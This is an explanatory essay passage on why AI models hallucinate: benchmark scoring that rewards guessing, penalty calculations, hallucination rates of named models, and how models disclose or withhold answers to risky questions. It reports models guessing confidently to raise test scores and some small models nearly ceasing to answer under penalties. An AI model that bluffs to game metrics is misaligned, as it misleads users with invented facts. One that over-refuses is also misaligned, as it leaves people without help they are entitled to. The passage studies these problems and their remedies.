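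Kalai and colleagues argue that if a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than one with the same knowledge that admits when it is unsure, although most users would be better off with the second. They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still rank "I don't know" below a fair reply that contained invented facts.

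They propose subtracting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, abstaining earns 0 and the model has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

This is above 0 only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A tester who wants models to answer only when they are more than *t* confident should therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, which looks like a slip.) With that penalty, a model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. The table shows how the expected score changes with confidence and penalty:

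| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Expected score at 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues also want each test's instructions to state the penalty for wrong answers, as some school and university entrance exams have done. Otherwise the instructions don't indicate how confident a model should be before it answers, and its score depends partly on whether its usual rate of guessing happens to suit the test.

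Penalties for wrong answers also cause problems. KnowRL's penalty made some small models almost stop answering. A three-way grade like SimpleQA's gives an evasive reply the same 0 as an honest admission of not knowing, so the penalty discourages guessing but doesn't encourage a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories are incomplete, but defend them as an improvement on two.

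### How often do current models guess?

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, tests models' factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly for which the model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial answer or none. The lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

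Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the test at maximum effort, with 79% of its answers correct. It also has the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. So about 12% of its answers were wrong, and about 9% were partial or not attempted. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all those not fully correct, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%.

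A model with a high hallucination rate can still give mostly correct answers. Fable gave a wrong answer to only about one question in eight, because there were few it couldn't answer correctly. Whether it is the best model to ask depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A hypothetical, more cautious model that got 55% right and 2% wrong and abstained on the rest would have a net score of 53, well below Fable's 67. But if each wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, the cautious model would score 49 and Fable 43.

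Rates can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. All these developers compete on much the same benchmarks, yet their rates vary widely, which suggests that ordinary scoring encourages guessing without making it unavoidable.

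### When answering would do harm

A harmful question differs from the others because the model may be able to interpret it correctly and answer it truthfully. Roberts allows participants to refuse a question. If the model does so, they never take the question up together, but it is still common ground that the user asked it, and the user presumably still wants to know the answer.

OpenAI used to train its models mainly to comply in full or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This works for openly malicious requests, but the same question can serve good or bad purposes. Someone who asks how burglars defeat a certain type of lock may be a burglar or may be choosing a lock. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method based on the safety of the reply instead of the user's apparent intent. It penalises replies that break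 the safety rules, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards the rest for being helpful. A model trained this way could explain which weaknesses to look for in a lock without giving instructions for opening one.

OpenAI reported that the new method made replies safer on questions with both good and bad uses, made the remaining failures less serious, and made the models more helpful. These results come from the company's own tests, which did not measure whether users can tell that a reply is incomplete.

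There is a strong case for telling users when a model withholds part of an answer. Suppose someone choosing a lock asks for all its known weaknesses, and the model lists three but leaves out a fourth without saying so. By Grice's maxim of quantity, the reader will infer that there are only three, and may buy the lock for that reason. Saying "There is another weakness that I won't describe" prevents this mistake and lets an honest user ask a locksmith. Anthropic's constitution similarly says Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even when it doesn't say why.

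It can be right for a chat model to refuse without explaining why, because the explanation can give away the answer. Suppose a stranger asks, "Does the backup server still have its factory password?" If the model replies, "I can't say, because you could use it to get in", the stranger learns that the answer is yes. Even a bare refusal reveals this if the model would have said "No" whenever the answer was no. The refusal then rules out one of the question's two possible answers, which makes it a complete answer. To keep the question open, the model has to refuse in the same words whichever answer is true.

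Giving a reason can also show a user how to reword a harmful request, or make an honest user feel suspected. But a user who gets no reason can't correct a mistaken refusal, for example by explaining that they run the server. A reply such as "I don't discuss this server's security settings with anyone, but the office manager can" avoids most of these problems. It gives a general rule that reveals nothing about the password, and it tells the user where to get an answer.
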